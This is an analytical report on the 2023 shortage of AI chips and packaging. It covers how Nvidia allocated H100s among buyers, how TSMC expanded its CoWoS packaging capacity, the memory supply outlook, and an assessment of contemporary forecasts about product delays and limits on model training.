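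Analysts with less to gain disagree about when the shortage will ease. Masters (2026), in *AI Has Rewritten the Semiconductor Memory Cycle*, a report for the research firm Gartner, expected DRAM to stay tight through 2030, with no real relief from new capacity before 2028. Counterpoint's Hwang (2026), in *Memory Solutions for Gen AI Part 27*, thought 2028 was the likely turning point. The most optimistic forecast came from Sigmaintell, a Beijing consultancy. Chiang (2026), in *Sigmaintell*, reported that the firm expected the gap between supply and demand to narrow significantly in 2027 and thought the market might shrink in 2029.

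A new memory factory costs $15 billion to $20 billion and takes several years to build, according to CSIS, so memory production is slower to expand than packaging. Micron expects the first wafers from a new factory in Idaho in mid-2027. A second Idaho factory should be running by the end of 2028, and one in New York should start supplying memory in 2030 or later. Counterpoint expects the industry's DRAM capacity to grow by 50 percent between 2026 and 2028, according to Hindustan Times. That would average about 22 percent a year, so prices would fall only if demand grew more slowly than it has recently.

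Demand could well slow, but the factories would still open, which is why Howell (2026) warned of overcapacity in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*. Memory companies tend to expand together when prices are high, and the new supply arrives years later, even if demand has fallen by then. In October 2026, SK Hynix had just reported record revenue, but its shares were about 50 percent below their mid-year peak because investors feared that AI spending would slow, according to Ganglani (2026), in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*. The company still planned to spend at least 40 trillion won ($30 billion) on capacity that year, a third more than in 2025.

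Memory makers are using contracts to pass some of this risk to their customers. Most of Micron's contracts run for five years and require customers to pay even if they no longer want the chips, according to Futurum Group's *Micron Q3 FY 2026*. Prices move within a band, and customers have backed the agreements with more than $22 billion in deposits and other commitments. Samsung is moving 60 to 70 percent of its capacity into binding multi-year agreements. SK Hynix's contracts cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, according to the company's earnings presentation. Hindustan Times reported that SK Hynix had sold out through 2029, which is hard to reconcile with that figure. If AI spending fell, these contracts would protect the memory makers' revenue for a while. They would not prevent a glut, because customers would still receive the chips and memory makers would have to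 sell any uncontracted output at the market price.

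## How Nvidia and the cloud companies divided the chips

In 2023 Nvidia decided how many H100s each customer could buy. Microsoft and Meta got the most, and a few start-ups with rich or well-connected backers also did well. Most other start-ups had to rent whatever the cloud companies had left.

### Why Nvidia did not simply raise prices

A seller with too little stock can raise its price to the market-clearing level, where customers want to buy no more than it has. In 2023 a higher price would have produced few extra H100s for several months, because TSMC could not package them. It would mainly have changed who got the chips and how much Nvidia earned.

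Nvidia could probably have charged more. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to Sell 550,000 H100 GPUs for AI in 2023* (2023) put the cheapest H100 card at around $30,000 in the United States and up to $70,000 in China. The Chinese price exaggerates the gap because US rules already barred Nvidia from selling the H100 in China, so buyers had to get around the ban.

In the April 2026 interview *Jensen Huang*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Nvidia's chief executive why he didn't sell chips to the highest bidder. Huang said that Nvidia never did so and that it was "a bad business practice". He wanted customers to be able to rely on a quoted price even if demand then soared. But the August 2023 essay *Nvidia H100 GPUs* had described Nvidia as raising prices "to some extent". Outsiders could not easily check whether prices had risen, because Nvidia published no prices for its best H100 products and charged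 different customers different amounts.

Nvidia also had to keep its biggest customers happy. Large cloud companies provided more than half of its data-centre revenue in the quarter ending in January 2024, according to Nvidia's *Q4FY24 CFO Commentary*, and several were designing their own chips. Robison pointed out that customers who suspected favouritism might order more than they needed or turn to AMD. Fortune (2024) reported in September that customers thought every chip gave whoever received it an advantage over everyone else.

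An auction would probably have sent even more chips to the richest companies, leaving Nvidia more dependent on them. The Decoder reported that Nvidia sold many H100s to CoreWeave, Lambda and Crusoe, three small cloud companies, to help them compete with the large ones. Huang rejected this idea when Patel put it to him, although he had just said that CoreWeave would not exist without Nvidia's support. He explained that Nvidia invests in companies that have a business plan and expertise but need money to get started. His answer doesn't settle whether the same companies also got more chips.

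### How an allocation worked

According to Pascal's essay, Nvidia gave each cloud company an allocation of chips, and the company could get more by naming the customer who would use them. If Microsoft asked for 10,000 H100s for its Azure cloud in general, they counted against its allocation, but Nvidia might supply an extra 10,000 for Inflection if it was keen on that customer. Nvidia preferred famous brands and start-ups with strong pedigrees.

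An executive at a small cloud company told Pascal that this seemed right, and gave the example of Inflection, which was testing a huge cluster at CoreWeave. Nvidia had invested in both companies. Sumability's *In an Unusual Move, Nvidia Wants to Know Its Customers’ Customers* (2023), a short summary of a July news story, also describes Nvidia asking small cloud companies who their customers were.

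Pascal was less sure that rival chips affected allocations. He suggested, in what he labelled as speculation, that Nvidia gave better allocations to cloud companies that were not building competitors to its GPUs, and that Oracle and Azure therefore had better relations with Nvidia than Google and Amazon did. Later in the essay he said without qualification that Nvidia would rather not give large allocations to Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which had chip projects, but he offered no new evidence. VentureBeat also attributed CoreWeave's generous supply to the fact that it was not building rival chips.

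A customer could get a larger allocation by committing to a bigger deal, paying more up front and looking like a low risk. A rich company could therefore still get ahead of other buyers without offering a higher price per chip.

Huang described a simpler system in 2026. Nvidia and its customers forecast demand together, customers place purchase orders, and Nvidia fills them first come, first served, though it may serve someone else first if a customer's data centre isn't ready. He had made the point about unfinished data centres on the February 2024 investor call, according to Insider Monkey's *NVIDIA Corporation (NASDAQ:NVDA) Q4 2024 Earnings Call Transcript*. The two accounts are compatible if Nvidia first decided how much each customer could order and then scheduled deliveries by order date. But a strict queue would leave Nvidia little room to give favoured start-ups extra chips.

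Charlie Boyle, the Nvidia executive who objected to the phrase "GPU shortage", told VentureBeat that the company was "building plenty". He attributed much of the problem at cloud companies to capacity they had sold in advance. *GPU Shortage Intensifies* noted that start-ups that needed thousands of H100s had few options left. Advance sales explain how some companies could expand quickly while others found nothing. CRN's *Seven Things To Know About CoreWeave’s S-1*, an article on the company's stock-market filing, reported that 88 percent of CoreWeave's 2023 revenue came from contracts to reserve capacity. These contracts typically ran for two to five years, and customers had to pay whether or not they used the capacity.

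### Who got the H100s

CoreWeave was the first cloud company to offer H100s. Azure announced a preview on 13 March 2023, and Google Cloud followed with a private preview on 10 May. In August, CoreWeave's co-founder Brannin McBee said that customers could not get H100s from Google until the last quarter of the year, and that he thought the same was true of Amazon.

Two sets of estimates show how the chips were divided. Pascal guessed how many H100s some cloud companies had in August. The research firm Omdia later estimated purchases, and Tom's Hardware reported its figures in *Nvidia sold half a million H100 AI GPUs in Q3*.

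| Company | Pascal, August 2023 | Omdia, purchases in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 10,000–40,000 | up to 150,000 |
| Meta | no estimate | up to 150,000 |
| Google | about 25,000 | 50,000 |
| Oracle | similar to Microsoft | 50,000 |
| Amazon | no estimate | 50,000 |
| Tencent | no estimate | 50,000 |
| CoreWeave | 35,000–40,000, including chips not yet running | no estimate |

Omdia's numbers probably cover the whole year. They total 500,000, about as many A100s and H100s as Omdia estimated Nvidia sold to all customers in the August–October quarter alone. Tencent's chips were presumably H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had weakened to comply with US export rules.

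Omdia's estimates may be too high even as annual figures. In August, people close to Nvidia and TSMC told the Financial Times that Nvidia would ship about 550,000 H100s in 2023. At that total, the five American companies on Omdia's list would have received more than 80 percent of them. Epoch AI estimates that the same five provided only about half of Nvidia's revenue from its leading AI chips between 2023 and 2025. Either Nvidia shipped well over 550,000 H100s or Omdia overestimated how many the largest buyers received.

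Omdia's estimates give only weak support to the theory that Nvidia punished companies with rival chips. Microsoft was designing its own chip and still tied for the most H100s bought. Oracle, which Nvidia supposedly favoured, bought no more than Google or Amazon. Google and Amazon may also have wanted fewer H100s because they could rent out their own accelerators.

Pascal wrote that CoreWeave had more H100s than Google Cloud, but he was comparing CoreWeave's bookings with chips that Google already had. According to CoreWeave's filing, it had more than 17,000 GPUs of all kinds at the end of 2022 and 53,000 a year later. Unless it retired many older chips, it was running at most about 36,000 H100s at the end of 2023. By then Google had probably overtaken it. CoreWeave's share was still very large for a company with $229 million in annual revenue.

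Most of Azure's H100s went to OpenAI, in which Microsoft was the largest investor. In March 2023 The Information reported that Microsoft was rationing AI hardware among its internal teams so that it could run Bing's new chatbot and AI features for Office. At least one outside customer was facing a long wait to use OpenAI's models through Azure. An anonymous source told Pascal that Microsoft employees queued for GPUs the way people queued for a university mainframe in the 1970s.

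Microsoft also rented GPUs from CoreWeave and provided 35 percent of CoreWeave's revenue that year. According to *Computational Power and AI*, a report by Vipra and Myers West (2023) for the AI Now Institute, an American research group, Microsoft considered sharing servers with Oracle. Omdia estimated that Microsoft bought about 485,000 chips of the H100's generation in 2024, more than twice as many as Meta (Fortune, December 2024).

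Inflection was barely a year old when the shortage began. Its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, told Pascal that all 22,000 of its H100s would be running by December. Inflection would then have had about as many H100s as Google Cloud had in August.

### The count of 432,000 wanted H100s

Pascal's estimate of total demand became one of the most repeated numbers of the shortage. It came from adding up guesses about what each group of buyers might want:

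| Buyer | H100s wanted |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50,000 |
| Inflection | 22,000 |
| Meta | 100,000 |
| Azure, Google Cloud, Amazon and Oracle (30,000 each) | 120,000 |
| CoreWeave, Lambda and other small cloud companies | 100,000 |
| Anthropic, Helsing, Mistral and Character (10,000 each) | 40,000 |
| **Total** | **432,000** |

At $35,000 each, the 432,000 chips would cost $15.1 billion. The essay lists Meta at "maybe 25k" but adds that Pascal had heard 100,000 or more. The 432,000 total uses the higher figure. With 25,000 for Meta, the total is 357,000 chips, or $12.5 billion. VentureBeat repeated the 432,000 total but gave the lower figure for Meta.

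The AI developers other than Meta account for 112,000 of the chips, but most of those developers rented chips from cloud companies that are also in the table. OpenAI used Azure, for example, and Anthropic used Amazon and Google. If the cloud companies' figures already include all 112,000 chips, the real total was 320,000, worth $11.2 billion. If Meta's figure is also reduced to 25,000, the total falls to 245,000.

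The overlap was probably smaller than that, because OpenAI's 50,000 is more than the 30,000 listed for Azure. But if Microsoft rented H100s from CoreWeave to serve OpenAI, the estimates for all three companies may include the same chips. CRN reported that CoreWeave's three largest customers provided 73 percent of its revenue in 2023, so a few customers could account for much of a small cloud company's demand for H100s.

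Fear of scarcity inflated demand in another way. A start-up that needs 1,000 H100s now and another 1,000 next year would normally order 1,000 now. If it expects to find none next year, it orders 2,000 today. If it asks two cloud companies for 2,000 each and both pass the request to Nvidia, Nvidia receives requests for 4,000 chips when the start-up needs only 1,000 now. Asking for the names of end customers would help Nvidia spot the duplicate, but not the early order. A queue encourages early orders, because customers who wait until they need the chips end up at the back.

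One cloud executive described the result to Pascal as a cycle in which scarcity made GPUs look like a competitive advantage, so companies hoarded them and made the scarcity worse. Patel and colleagues saw companies rushing to buy GPUs for products that might have no market. They knew of more than a dozen large businesses trying to train language models on their own data, and reported that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were each seeking hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of GPUs. *All I Want For Christmas is GPUs* (Palazzolo, 2023) reported that some venture capital firms offered GPUs to start-ups to persuade them to accept investment.

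These problems may have made the 432,000 estimate far too high, but Pascal's guesses for the biggest buyers were probably too low. His figures for Meta, OpenAI and the four large cloud companies add up to 270,000, while Omdia estimated that Meta and those cloud companies, including Microsoft, which hosted OpenAI, bought as many as 450,000 in 2023. He also left out banks, trading firms and all of China. Some of the largest errors raise the count and others lower it, so it is a poor guide to how many more H100s Nvidia could have sold.

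### Chinese orders and the export controls

The US government barred Nvidia from selling the A100 and H100 to Chinese companies, so they bought the A800 and H800, versions with slower links between chips. In the summer of 2023 they feared that the government would ban these too, which gave them a particular reason to buy early.

That August the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips, according to Data Center Dynamics. About $1 billion was for roughly 100,000 A800s to be delivered in 2023, and $4 billion was for 2024. ByteDance alone had ordered almost 70,000 A800s for 2024. Nvidia replied that internet and cloud companies often order many months ahead (Qian 2023, *Web Giants Spend Big Each Year, Nvidia Says*). That is true, but expecting a ban gives a company reason to order even earlier.

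The US government announced the wider ban in mid-October. It was due to take effect on 17 November, but Nvidia disclosed on 24 October that the government had applied it to the company's chips immediately. Lim (2023), in *Nvidia wobbles on fear U.S. export rules could force it to cancel*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Nvidia had already completed its Chinese orders for 2023 and had been trying to deliver some 2024 orders early. More than $5 billion of 2024 orders were now at risk.

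These orders competed with American ones because the A800 and H800 needed the same CoWoS packaging as the H100. Fear of the ban therefore worsened the shortage elsewhere in 2023, and the ban itself freed some supply for 2024. Nvidia told Lim that it was working to allocate its advanced chips to customers in the United States and elsewhere, and that it expected no meaningful near-term effect on its business. About a third of its data-centre revenue for the August–October quarter was at risk. Chinese companies kept buying the Nvidia chips that the rules allowed, and Omdia estimated that ByteDance and Tencent each bought about 230,000 in 2024.

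### Who went without

Start-ups without a powerful backer had the hardest time. In April 2023 Johnny Dallas, founder of the cloud-software company Zeet, said that a start-up might get one server but had no chance of five, according to Slashdot's *AI Developers Stymied by Server Shortage at AWS, Microsoft, Google*. Sharon Zhou, who ran the start-up Lamini, compared GPUs to toilet paper during the pandemic and said that getting them was "about who you know" (*The AI Boom Runs on Chips but Their Supply Trails Demand*). Jean Paoli, founder of the start-up Docugami, applied for a government grant that came with access to chips, and two of his scientists used old gaming cards, the Deccan Herald reported. Fangbo Tao, co-founder of Mindverse.AI in Singapore, blamed big companies for "stockpiling GPUs" in The Business Standard's *AI chip crunch*.

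Start-ups with money fared better. Small cloud companies were signing three-year contracts worth $10 million to $50 million with new, often little-known AI developers for a few hundred to a few thousand GPUs each. The same divide appeared in a later shortage, when Microsoft and other cloud companies moved GPUs to their own teams and larger customers (Holmes, Gardizy and Palazzolo, in *Microsoft Tightens Grip on GPUs, Pressuring AI Customers*). That time, even start-ups with well-known investors had trouble getting GPUs.

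Universities were also badly placed, but only partly because of the shortage. Vipra and Myers West noted that in recent years the largest model from a university had used 1 percent of the computing power of the largest from industry. That gap existed before the H100 shortage and came largely from differences in funding. The British government planned to spend £100 million on computing capacity, enough to buy roughly 3,000 to 4,000 H100s at 2023 prices, while Inflection was installing 22,000.

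The shortage affected large companies mostly in their products. Microsoft held back some internal projects, and OpenAI delayed features for its users. Both companies had fewer chips than they wanted, and these projects and features competed with training for them. But the developers of the largest models had the best access to H100s. OpenAI had priority access to Azure's supply, Meta was buying on the same scale as Microsoft, and Google had TPUs as well as H100s. The shortage was more likely to delay their large training runs than to prevent them.

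## What people predicted in 2023

During 2023 people blamed the GPU shortage for holding back new AI products and for slowing work on the next generation of models. Some said it would help end the growth of models, and many guessed how long it would last. Commentators often did not distinguish between these four claims, although any one could be true without the others. For example, a company could delay a feature because it has too few chips to run it for customers, while still training its largest model yet.

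### Delayed products

The evidence for this claim came mainly from OpenAI. In May 2023 Sam Altman met about 20 developers in London, including Raza Habib, head of the AI company Humanloop. Habib wrote in his account of the meeting, *OpenAI's plans according to Sam Altman* (2023), that a lack of GPUs was delaying many of OpenAI's short-term plans. Kahn reported in *A blog post detailed a Sam Altman freakout* (2023) that the post was soon taken down at OpenAI's request, but copies were already circulating.

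The first delay affected longer inputs. Most customers could use GPT-4 with about 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, counting the prompt and the reply. OpenAI had announced a 32,000-token version in March, but few people had access to it. A step in language models called attention compares each token with the others, so four times as many tokens need about sixteen times as many comparisons.

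The shortage also limited fine-tuning, in which customers train a finished model further on their own examples. OpenAI was not yet using the more efficient methods that leave most of the model unchanged. Image input, which OpenAI had demonstrated in March, would not reach everyone until 2024, when more GPUs would be running. Even customers willing to commit $100,000 up front for a private copy of a model could not always get one. Altman blamed the shortage for most complaints that OpenAI's service was slow and unreliable.

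That month he also told the US Senate that OpenAI was so short of GPUs that "the less people that use the tool, the better", as Fung reported for CNN in *The big bottleneck for AI*. In July Patel and colleagues wrote that OpenAI could not release longer inputs or image features because it lacked GPUs. They named no source, so they may have been repeating Habib's account.

If the claim is right, OpenAI had working features that it did not have enough GPUs to run for everyone, and it would have released them as new GPUs arrived. Internal records showing that engineers were still building those features in mid-2023 would count against it. The claim gained some support in October, when the computer scientist Narayanan (2023) summarised a talk in which an OpenAI speaker said that the company had products ready to ship but knew it could not handle the load. Holmes and McLaughlin reported in *Microsoft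 Rations Access to AI Hardware for Internal Teams* that Microsoft was rationing hardware among its own teams, which makes the explanation credible, even though a shortage is a flattering excuse for a late product because it implies that customers want more than the company can supply.

Everything on Altman's list involved running finished models, except fine-tuning, which is small-scale training. He did not tell the developers that OpenAI had postponed a frontier training run.

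### A pause in frontier training

Early coverage was mostly about start-ups. In April 2023, The Information reported on businesses that could not rent enough machines to build their own AI software. On 12 April, Bourne wrote that the shortage could temporarily slow the whole generative AI market, which might give the US government time to catch up on regulation. He expected the delay to be shorter than the six-month pause some people in the industry wanted. He also thought the new H100 could ease the shortage, but within months it was the hardest chip to get.

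The boldest version of the prediction came in August, when Alberto Romero published *The GPU Shortage Has Forced AI Companies to Take a Break* in his newsletter, The Algorithmic Bridge (Romero, 2023). The full title adds that the break "could last until 2024". Romero wrote that AI companies had advanced by improving their algorithms, collecting more data and using more powerful hardware. When progress in one slowed, they could rely on the others. For example, a company without a better algorithm could use more GPUs, and one that could not afford more GPUs could train for longer on the data it had. Romero thought all three were now running out at about the same time, though he was confident that companies would find a way through.

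Twelve days later, Romero (2023) made a milder forecast in *ChatGPT Killed the Old AI*, writing that GPT-5 "may have to wait a bit longer than expected" and that Google's next model, Gemini, seemed to be on schedule. He now said the shortage was forcing companies to slow down their "short-term plans". Habib had used the same phrase about OpenAI's product features, so someone who read both could easily have concluded that OpenAI had said its next big model was late. Romero also wrote that AI companies do not design their own hardware, but Google designs its own TPUs, which may be one reason Gemini was on time.

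*Nvidia H100 GPUs* quotes Adam D'Angelo's remark about hidden limits on "product rollouts and model training". He was arguing that people underestimated the AI boom, and he expected progress to speed up once chip supply met demand. His claim about training is hard to check because he did not name a model or say how much larger or earlier its training run would have been with more chips.

To be testable, a forecast needs a specific outcome for training and a date. One version of Romero's "break" is that no developer would begin a run larger than GPT-4's before 2024. A weaker version is that the largest runs would grow more slowly than before the shortage. Outsiders can check both using estimates of the total FLOP used to train each new model and the dates when training began. The largest runs kept growing, which counts against a long pause, but it is harder to tell whether their growth slowed.

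Showing that the shortage delayed a particular training run is even harder, because it requires knowing when the developer planned to start. In February 2023, Morgan Stanley said that OpenAI was already training GPT-5 and would use 25,000 GPUs. Altman said in May that training had not begun. Anyone who believed the bank could have mistaken its error for a delay at OpenAI.

### The end of giant models

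In April 2023 Altman told an audience at MIT that "we're at the end of the era" of giant models and that OpenAI would improve its models in other ways. VentureBeat attributed the change to rising costs and diminishing returns. It named the expense of GPUs as a major cause, but acknowledged that Altman had not cited it directly. Meyer (2023) then repeated the inference about cost in the Fortune article *OpenAI's Sam Altman says giant A.I. models are over*.

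VentureBeat's article said that training ChatGPT had reportedly taken more than 10,000 GPUs and that an H100 cost as much as $30,603. Ten thousand H100s at that price would cost about $306 million. Few start-ups could pay that, but Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, and a company can use the same chips for several training runs. The article also reported that Elon Musk had just bought 10,000 GPUs for a new AI company, which suggests that the cost did not deter at least one wealthy newcomer.

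Altman's stated reason was that people paid too much attention to parameter count, the number of adjustable values in a model. He compared this to chipmakers competing in the 1990s and 2000s to advertise more gigahertz. He thought parameter counts might well keep rising, but he would be happy to get better results from a smaller model or from several models working together. He also mentioned physical limits on how many data centres OpenAI could build and how quickly, which is closer to an argument about supply.

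Aidan Gomez, chief executive of OpenAI's competitor Cohere, did not think GPUs were the main reason for Altman's comments. He told VentureBeat that the industry had realised over the previous year that "we may have made models larger than necessary". If he was right, developers would have moved towards smaller models even with cheap and plentiful GPUs.

Smaller models would not necessarily have reduced the need for chips, either. Training FLOP are roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens, so a model with half as many parameters, trained on four times as much text, needs about twice as many FLOP. Training runs could therefore become much larger even if parameter counts stopped growing.

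At the London meeting, Altman said the press had misunderstood him. Habib reported that OpenAI's internal data still followed the scaling laws, the measured relationships between a model's size and its performance. OpenAI had made its models millions of times bigger in a few years. It could not continue at that rate, but it still expected them to "double or triple in size each year".

Kahn summarised this as models two or three times bigger than GPT-4, leaving out "each year". The omission matters because three years of doubling would make a model 8 times as big, and three years of tripling would make it 27 times as big. Kahn was relying on Habib's post, so Habib's version is more reliable. If OpenAI increased its training text at the same rate as its models, the FLOP needed to train each new model would grow four- to ninefold a year. Habib thought the continued success of scaling suggested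 that artificial general intelligence could arrive sooner.

Sid Sheth, the founder of the chip start-up d-Matrix, told CNN in August that companies without enough chips were learning to be more efficient and might use smaller models that were easier to train. He called the shortage "a blessing in disguise". Sheth was talking about companies that could not get chips, so he could be right even if OpenAI and Google built ever larger models.

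VentureBeat's interpretation was that the leading models would stop gaining parameters and that GPU costs would be the reason. Outsiders can only estimate parameter counts for companies that keep them secret. Data on training spending would help to test whether cost was the reason. If developers kept their models small but spent several times as much on training each one, they could evidently have afforded bigger models.

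### How long the shortage would last

Forecasts of the shortage's end were easier to check, because most came with dates.

| Who | When | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | 5 July 2023 | H100 sold out until the first quarter of 2024 |
| Patel and colleagues | 26 July 2023 | GPU shortages through the second quarter of 2024 |
| C.C. Wei, TSMC, quoted by Shilov | 2023 earnings call | CoWoS supply less tight in 2024, probably towards the end of the year |
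| Analysts and industry experts quoted by Fung | August 2023 | Perhaps no real improvement for at least a year; full relief could take two to three years |
| Pascal, in *Nvidia H100 GPUs* | August 2023 | Large orders hard to fill until at least the end of 2023, and perhaps for part of 2024 |
| Mark Liu, TSMC, quoted by Shilov | 6 September 2023 | CoWoS shortage eased in a year and a half, or about March 2025 |

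TSMC chairman Mark Liu told Nikkei Asia at the Semicon Taiwan trade show that demand for CoWoS, TSMC's advanced chip-packaging technology, had tripled in a year, according to SiliconANGLE (2023). He called the shortage temporary.

In September 2023, TSMC was trying to meet about 80 percent of its customers' CoWoS needs. If demand had stayed the same, 25 percent more capacity would have closed the gap. Wei had already said that capacity would double in 2024, which would have covered 1.6 times the September demand. Liu still expected the shortage to last into 2025, so he probably thought that demand would keep rising steeply or that much of the new capacity would arrive late in 2024.

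The forecasts also described different events. Patel and colleagues' first date applied only to the H100. Their second, given three weeks later, was about three months further away and applied to GPU shortages in general. Liu and Wei were talking about CoWoS packaging for all of TSMC's customers, which could remain scarce after H100s became easy to buy if newer accelerators used up the extra capacity. The H100 forecast should therefore be judged by how long a new buyer had to wait in early 2024, and Liu's by the share of CoWoS orders that TSMC could fill in the spring of 2025.

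Waits for H100s fell sharply in early 2024, close to when Patel and colleagues had predicted. But TSMC was again unable to meet AI demand in September 2026, according to IntelliNews' *Taiwan's TSMC building 25 chip and packaging plants this year* (2026).

### The case against a cap

Dylan Patel, who led the writing of both July forecasts, expected a long shortage but thought hardware would not hold back the largest models. He explained why in *Dylan Patel on the Deep Learning Supply Chain*, an interview with The Inside View at a machine-learning conference that summer. He said Nvidia was shipping more data-centre computing power in 2023 than in its entire previous history. It was selling more chips, including over a million A100s and H100s that year, and each H100 was by his estimate four to five times as powerful as its predecessor. Chips were scarce because demand had grown even faster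 than supply.

Dylan Patel expected five to seven companies to train models with as many total FLOP as GPT-4 within a year. He also saw no reason why OpenAI, Meta and others could not use 125,000 H100s for their next very large models, perhaps within a year or two. He counted each H100 as three times as fast as an A100, so 125,000 of them would match 375,000 A100s. If GPT-4 was trained on 10,000 to 25,000 A100s, as Pascal estimated, a run of the same length on the H100s would use 15 to 38 times as many FLOP.

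His estimates of supply make this timetable plausible. He thought OpenAI would get 30,000 or 40,000 H100s through Microsoft in the third quarter of 2023. At that rate, it would have 125,000 in about a year. But OpenAI would have to reserve all of them for one training run, while it was already delaying features because it had too few GPUs to serve its users.

He was less convincing when he said humanity could "easily" train a model with 1,000 times the compute of GPT-4. That would take 27 to 67 times as much compute as his example of 125,000 H100s. He said the supply chain was preparing to ship a huge number of GPUs in 2024, but gave no figures to show that one developer could get enough of them for such a model.

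The clearest numerical forecast was about Google. On 28 August, in *Google Gemini Eats The World*, Patel and Nishball (2023) predicted that Google would reach five times GPT-4's pre-training FLOP by the end of 2023, and that its planned computers would let it reach 20 times by the end of 2024. (Pre-training is the main stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text.) Google could use its own TPUs, so it did not depend on an allocation from Nvidia, but it still needed TSMC to make and package the chips.

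Patel and Nishball also expected the world to have more than 3.5 million H100s by the end of 2024. Nvidia would have needed more than two years to make that many at 400,000 a quarter, so they were assuming a large further increase in production. They still thought that companies such as Hugging Face, Databricks and Together, which they called "GPU-poor", would struggle to compete, while a handful of others had at least 20,000 A100s or H100s each. On this view, the shortage could severely limit most developers without limiting the largest training runs.

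### Why so few forecasts gave a number

People usually implied that chip supply would cap training by reasoning from "companies cannot get enough GPUs" to "models will stop growing". Few seem to have said how large a model the available chips would allow.

On a related forecasting question, Metaculus' *What will the most expensive AI training run be*, the median forecast for 2023 was $127.7 million and the answer was $178 million. This result is a poor test of whether chip supply capped training, because scarcity can make a training run more expensive as well as smaller.

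Another question, Metaculus' *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used*, measured computing work directly. A petaFLOPS-day is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. One median forecast was about 17,000 petaFLOPS-days (1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP), and the actual figure was 321,000 (2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP), about 19 times as many. The forecasters underestimated growth, but nothing shows that they were thinking of a chip shortage, and they may have made their forecasts before it began.

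*XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* describes a forecasting tournament that asked how much would be spent on computing for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024. Participants stopped updating their answers on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Putting a number on the cap would have exposed a problem with the argument, because the cap could still have allowed a run much larger than GPT-4's. Suppose someone in August 2023 had predicted that no developer could use more than 50,000 H100s, the top of Musk's guess for GPT-5, for a single run before 2025. Pascal's essay put the H100 at 2.3 times the training speed of an A100, so those chips would match 115,000 A100s. In the same training time as GPT-4's run, they could complete roughly 5 to 12 times as many FLOP.

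Inflection already expected to have 22,000 H100s by December. A forecaster who predicted that growth would stop at GPT-4's level would have had to believe that no developer could assemble more than about 4,300 to 10,900.

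## How TSMC expanded packaging capacity

TSMC's CoWoS capacity grew almost fivefold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. In 2024 it grew faster than TSMC had promised. Demand also kept rising, and in 2026 TSMC still could not fill all its customers' orders.

### Estimates of capacity

When an analyst asked about CoWoS capacity in July 2023, TSMC's C.C. Wei replied, "I will not give you the exact number" (TSMC, *Q2 2023 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2023). TSMC's managers also declined to give analysts a figure for 2026 in October 2025, according to VectorShift's *2025 q3 summary*.

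Outsiders estimate TSMC's CoWoS capacity using information from companies that deal with it. Equipment makers know which machines TSMC has ordered and can estimate how many wafers those machines will handle. Eastmoney's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026), a Chinese news item from July, gives their figures: a little over 30,000 wafers per month in 2024, 70,000 in 2025 and more than 130,000 at the end of 2026. Analysts can also work from demand, by estimating how many accelerators each company will sell and dividing by the number of packages that fit on a wafer.

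Epoch AI takes its year-end capacity figures from TrendForce and the industry website SemiWiki, and assumes that capacity rose in a straight line between them. Because packaging comes about eight weeks before sale, it matches the chips sold in 2025 with the 580,000 to 625,000 wafers TSMC could process from about November 2024 to November 2025. Epoch AI separately estimates, mostly from sales and company accounts, that the four largest chip designers used about 90 percent of that total. If real capacity had been a fifth lower, those four companies would have used more wafers than TSMC could process. This is only a rough check because Epoch AI has to infer chip sales from revenue and assumed prices.

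The estimates for 2026 vary more. World Journal's *台積電號召夥伴 加入衝刺先進封裝*, a Chinese-language article from June, gives 120,000 to 140,000 wafers per month. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*, from October, cites industry estimates of just over 106,000. Each multiple in the table compares an estimate's midpoint with the previous year's midpoint.

| End of year | Wafers per month | Multiple of previous year | Source |
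|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | – | Epoch AI |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 2.6 | Epoch AI |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 1.9 | Epoch AI |
| 2026 | over 106,000 | 1.5 | Tom's Hardware |
| 2026 | 120,000–140,000 | 1.9 | World Journal |
| 2026 | over 130,000 | 1.9 | Eastmoney |

Equipment makers said TSMC had originally planned 110,000 for the end of 2026 and then raised the figure. The estimate of 106,000 is close to the original plan, so it may be out of date.

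On the July 2023 call, Wei said that "roughly probably 2x of the capacity will be added" in 2024, which would literally mean tripling it. TSMC later corrected the transcript to say that capacity would double in 2024 compared with 2023. Year-end estimates show that TSMC beat that target, with capacity rising from a midpoint of 14,500 wafers per month in 2023 to 37,500 in 2024. Even from the high end of the 2023 range (16,000) to the low end of the 2024 range (35,000), capacity more than doubled. TSMC may have been comparing whole years instead of year-ends, but it beat the target on that reading too. Average capacity was about 26,000 in 2024 and probably around 10,000 in 2023, given DigiTimes' figure of 8,000 for the middle of that year.

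By the end of 2024 TSMC could package at least twice as much as its customers had wanted in September 2023. But in October 2025 its managers still described capacity for AI chips as very tight. Mark Liu had expected the shortage to ease by March of that year.

### Where the extra capacity came from

TSMC could expand quickly in 2023 partly because it already had an empty building. In 2020 it had started work on a large packaging factory at Zhunan, in north-western Taiwan, which opened in June 2023. The factory had more dust-controlled cleanroom space than all of TSMC's other advanced packaging factories combined. TSMC still had to buy and install machines, but these normally took three to six months to arrive, far less time than building a new factory. It could also reuse some machines from its smartphone packaging process, called InFO or "fan-out".

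New buildings came too late to add much to the supply of H100s. In September 2023 TSMC was spending nearly $3 billion on a packaging factory that it expected to open by 2027, according to Maruccia in *AI GPU accelerators will be in short supply for two more years*. In August 2024 TSMC bought a disused display factory in Tainan from the panel maker Innolux for about NT$17 billion, or a little over $500 million. It could convert that building while it waited for new ones.

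By 2026 TSMC was building on a much larger scale. 张's *台积电法说会*, a Chinese report on the company's earnings call, quotes Wei as saying in October that TSMC had nearly 25 construction projects under way around the world. The company plans a total of 13 packaging and advanced logic factories in Taiwan over the next several years. Eastmoney reported that builders were working in shifts around the clock at almost all of TSMC's new sites.

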